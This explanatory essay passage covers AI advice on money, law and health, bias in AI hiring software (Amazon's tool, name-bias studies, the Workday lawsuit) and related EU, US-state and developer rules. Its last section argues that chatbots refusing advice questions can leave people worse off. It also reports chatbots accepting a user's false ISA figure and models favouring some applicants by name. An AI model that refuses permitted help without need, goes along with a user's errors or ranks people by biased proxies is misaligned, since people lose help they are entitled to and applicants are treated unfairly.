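There is less evidence about law and money, and most of it concerns the quality of answers. In November 2025, the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions on subjects including money, law and health to six AI tools and scored them between 55% and 71%. One question was about how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, but people in Britain could put only £20,000 a year into these tax-free accounts. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules.

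This resembles the failures in the Oxford trial, because the mistake was already in the user's question. A human adviser would probably have corrected the figure before discussing investments.

In experiments with 288 people, Schneiders and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, found that participants were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's if nobody told them which was which. The study doesn't show whose advice would have led to better outcomes.

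Chen and colleagues cite research by Shah and Levy (2026), which found that generative AI has substantially increased the number of people representing themselves in US federal civil courts. This may help people who would otherwise have dropped a valid claim, but others who could have found a lawyer may represent themselves instead and lose. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how the claims ended and what the people would have done without AI.

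### How software screens job applicants

In hiring, an AI output can harm someone who did not request it. A large employer may receive hundreds of applications for one job, so it uses software to sort them before a recruiter reads them.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The software extracts details from CVs, forms and sometimes tests or videos | It misreads a CV with an unusual layout |
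| Score | A model compares each person with the job description or with past hires | Past hires reflect past discrimination |
| Display | The recruiter gets a ranked list or a label such as "strong match" | The recruiter never opens the applications at the bottom |
| Decision | The recruiter chooses whom to interview | The recruiter treats the score as a measure of ability |

Removing names and other personal details from applications doesn't necessarily remove bias, because what remains can reveal the same information. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped an experimental hiring tool trained on ten years of mostly male applications. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". A gap in employment can also indicate an illness or a pregnancy.

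Suppose 300 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the recruiter reads only the 50 highest-scoring applications, of which 36 are from men and 14 from women. The software has passed 12% of the men and 7% of the women. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that compares the two rates:

**7% ÷ 12% ≈ 58%**

A ratio below 80% suggests that the employer should investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination, since the two groups may have had different qualifications. A ratio above 80% doesn't prove fairness either.

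*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested whether names affect how language models screen CVs. The study changed only the names on more than 500 real CVs, to rule out differences in qualifications. Three language models then matched the CVs to job descriptions in nine occupations, in over three million comparisons. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the statistical tests, and women's names in only 11.1%. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

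Those percentages measure how consistently the models favored the same kind of applicant, not how many people would have lost an interview. The team tested openly available models from 2024 rather than the products employers buy, and the makers of those products may correct for such biases.

Human recruiters discriminate too. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names and equivalent CVs. Hiring software could discriminate less, and it is easier to test because an auditor can run the same CV through it a thousand times with different names. But biased software can do more harm than a biased recruiter at one employer, because it can reject the same person at every employer that uses it.

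Having a recruiter make the final decision may not do much to correct AI bias. In a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its preferences about 90% of the time.

### The case against Workday

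Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its software screened him out of more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday denies that its software discriminates.

The main legal question is whether the supplier of hiring software can be liable, or only the employers who use it. In July 2024, the judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she allowed Mobley to pursue the age claims on behalf of other applicants over 40.

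In June 2026, the court again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, this time including disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called this position "odd" because it seemed to imply that a Californian company must instead answer to the laws of every other state and country.

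These rulings let Mobley try to prove his case, but they don't establish that the software was biased. They still matter to other applicants, because a person rejected by 100 employers can hardly sue all of them, and perhaps none of those employers knows how the software produced its scores.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including decisions about recruitment, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. Organisations that use AI for these purposes will have to keep records, have trained people oversee the system and tell those affected about its use. The list doesn't include general medical, legal or financial advice from a chatbot, though software that counts as a medical device can be high-risk under the Act's product rules.

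Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which leaves job applicants without these protections for another 16 months. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay is meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply.

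Colorado has retreated further, replacing its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops organisations' duty to try to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports. It mainly requires notice, record-keeping and human review when automated tools materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, lending or healthcare (Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026)). The new law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

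Notice and review help someone who suspects a mistake in her own file. They are less useful against a bias that shows up only across thousands of applicants, because no single applicant can see it. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, as the Workday case shows, but someone first has to find evidence of the bias.

An Illinois law of August 2025 bans anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. It makes it hard for a company to sell an "AI therapist" in Illinois, but its effect is less clear when people tell a general chatbot about their depression,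 which they can still do.

California's AB 489 is narrower. Chen and colleagues explain that it bans wording or design that implies a licensed health professional is providing the care. This corrects one false belief without limiting what the chatbot can discuss.

### What AI companies require

Developers set their own conditions for the organisations and people who use their models. The table compares OpenAI's policy of October 2025, Anthropic's of September 2025 and Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services.

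| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | A licensed professional must be involved in tailored legal or medical advice, and people must review high-stakes decisions | A qualified professional must check high-risk outputs before they reach consumers | Decisions that could seriously affect someone need "appropriate human oversight" |
| Disclosure | No specific rule for these uses | Deployers must tell consumers that AI helped | Required where people might otherwise be deceived |
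| Example of a banned use | Predicting crime from personal traits alone | Deciding parole or sentencing | Social scoring |

These policies are hard to apply when someone asks ChatGPT about a rash. No professional is involved, yet OpenAI clearly wants people to ask such questions. When rumours spread in late 2025 that the new policy would end medical and legal answers, the company said ChatGPT's behaviour hadn't changed. Two months later it launched ChatGPT Health. In practice, the policy mostly restricts deployers that build advice products.

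Anthropic's requirements for high-risk uses apply only when consumers see the output. Employment is on Anthropic's list of high-risk uses, but a hiring tool may be exempt because it shows its rankings to recruiters.

All three companies rely on human review, which works only if the reviewer can notice mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a test in which 46 doctors made 736 decisions about skin problems with AI help. The AI made them more accurate overall, but they also accepted some of its wrong answers. In hiring, a reviewer who sees only the top 50 candidates can't tell whether the best one was ranked 51st. An employer could address this by having recruiters read a random sample of low-scoring applications without seeing the scores.

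### When refusing to answer does more harm

A developer could avoid giving bad advice by having its model refuse these questions and tell people to consult a professional. That does little harm to someone who has a doctor or lawyer, but many people can't afford one or would have to wait weeks. OpenAI says that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, and a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* argues that patients' reliance on chatbots reflects failures in access to healthcare (GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026)).

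Whether a chatbot's help improves a tenant's chances of fighting an eviction depends on whether she could get a lawyer instead. In an invented example, 1,000 tenants could each fight an eviction, and 200 of them can get a lawyer. A tenant has an 80% chance of keeping her home with a lawyer, 45% with a chatbot's help and 30% alone.

| What the chatbot does | Tenants who could get a lawyer | Tenants who couldn't | Homes kept |
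|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help | 160 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 400 |
| Helps, and nobody sees a lawyer | 90 of 200 | 360 of 800 | 450 |
| Helps, and refers those who can get a lawyer | 160 of 200 | 360 of 800 | 520 |

Refusal saves the fewest homes here, even compared with a chatbot that draws people away from lawyers. But this assumes the chatbot's help is better than none. If its help cut a tenant's chances of keeping their home from 30% to 25%, the policy in the last row would save only 360 homes, and refusing would be better. The Oxford trial shows that chatbots can leave people worse off, since people using them were worse at identifying medical conditions than people using their usual methods.

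The harm a mistake could cause also matters. Someone with a mild rash will probably come to little harm if a chatbot recommends the wrong cream, but a person with a sudden, severe headache could die if it tells her to lie down. If the chatbot declines to advise her and says only "see a doctor", she might book an appointment for next week and get help too late. She needs a short, specific instruction to get emergency help now, even though that is advice tailored to her.

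For most other questions, it is better for an AI to ask about the missing facts, answer as specifically as the facts allow, and say what would make professional help necessary. It should tell the man with the sore knee that ibuprofen could harm his kidneys and that a pharmacist can suggest something safer, often without an appointment.
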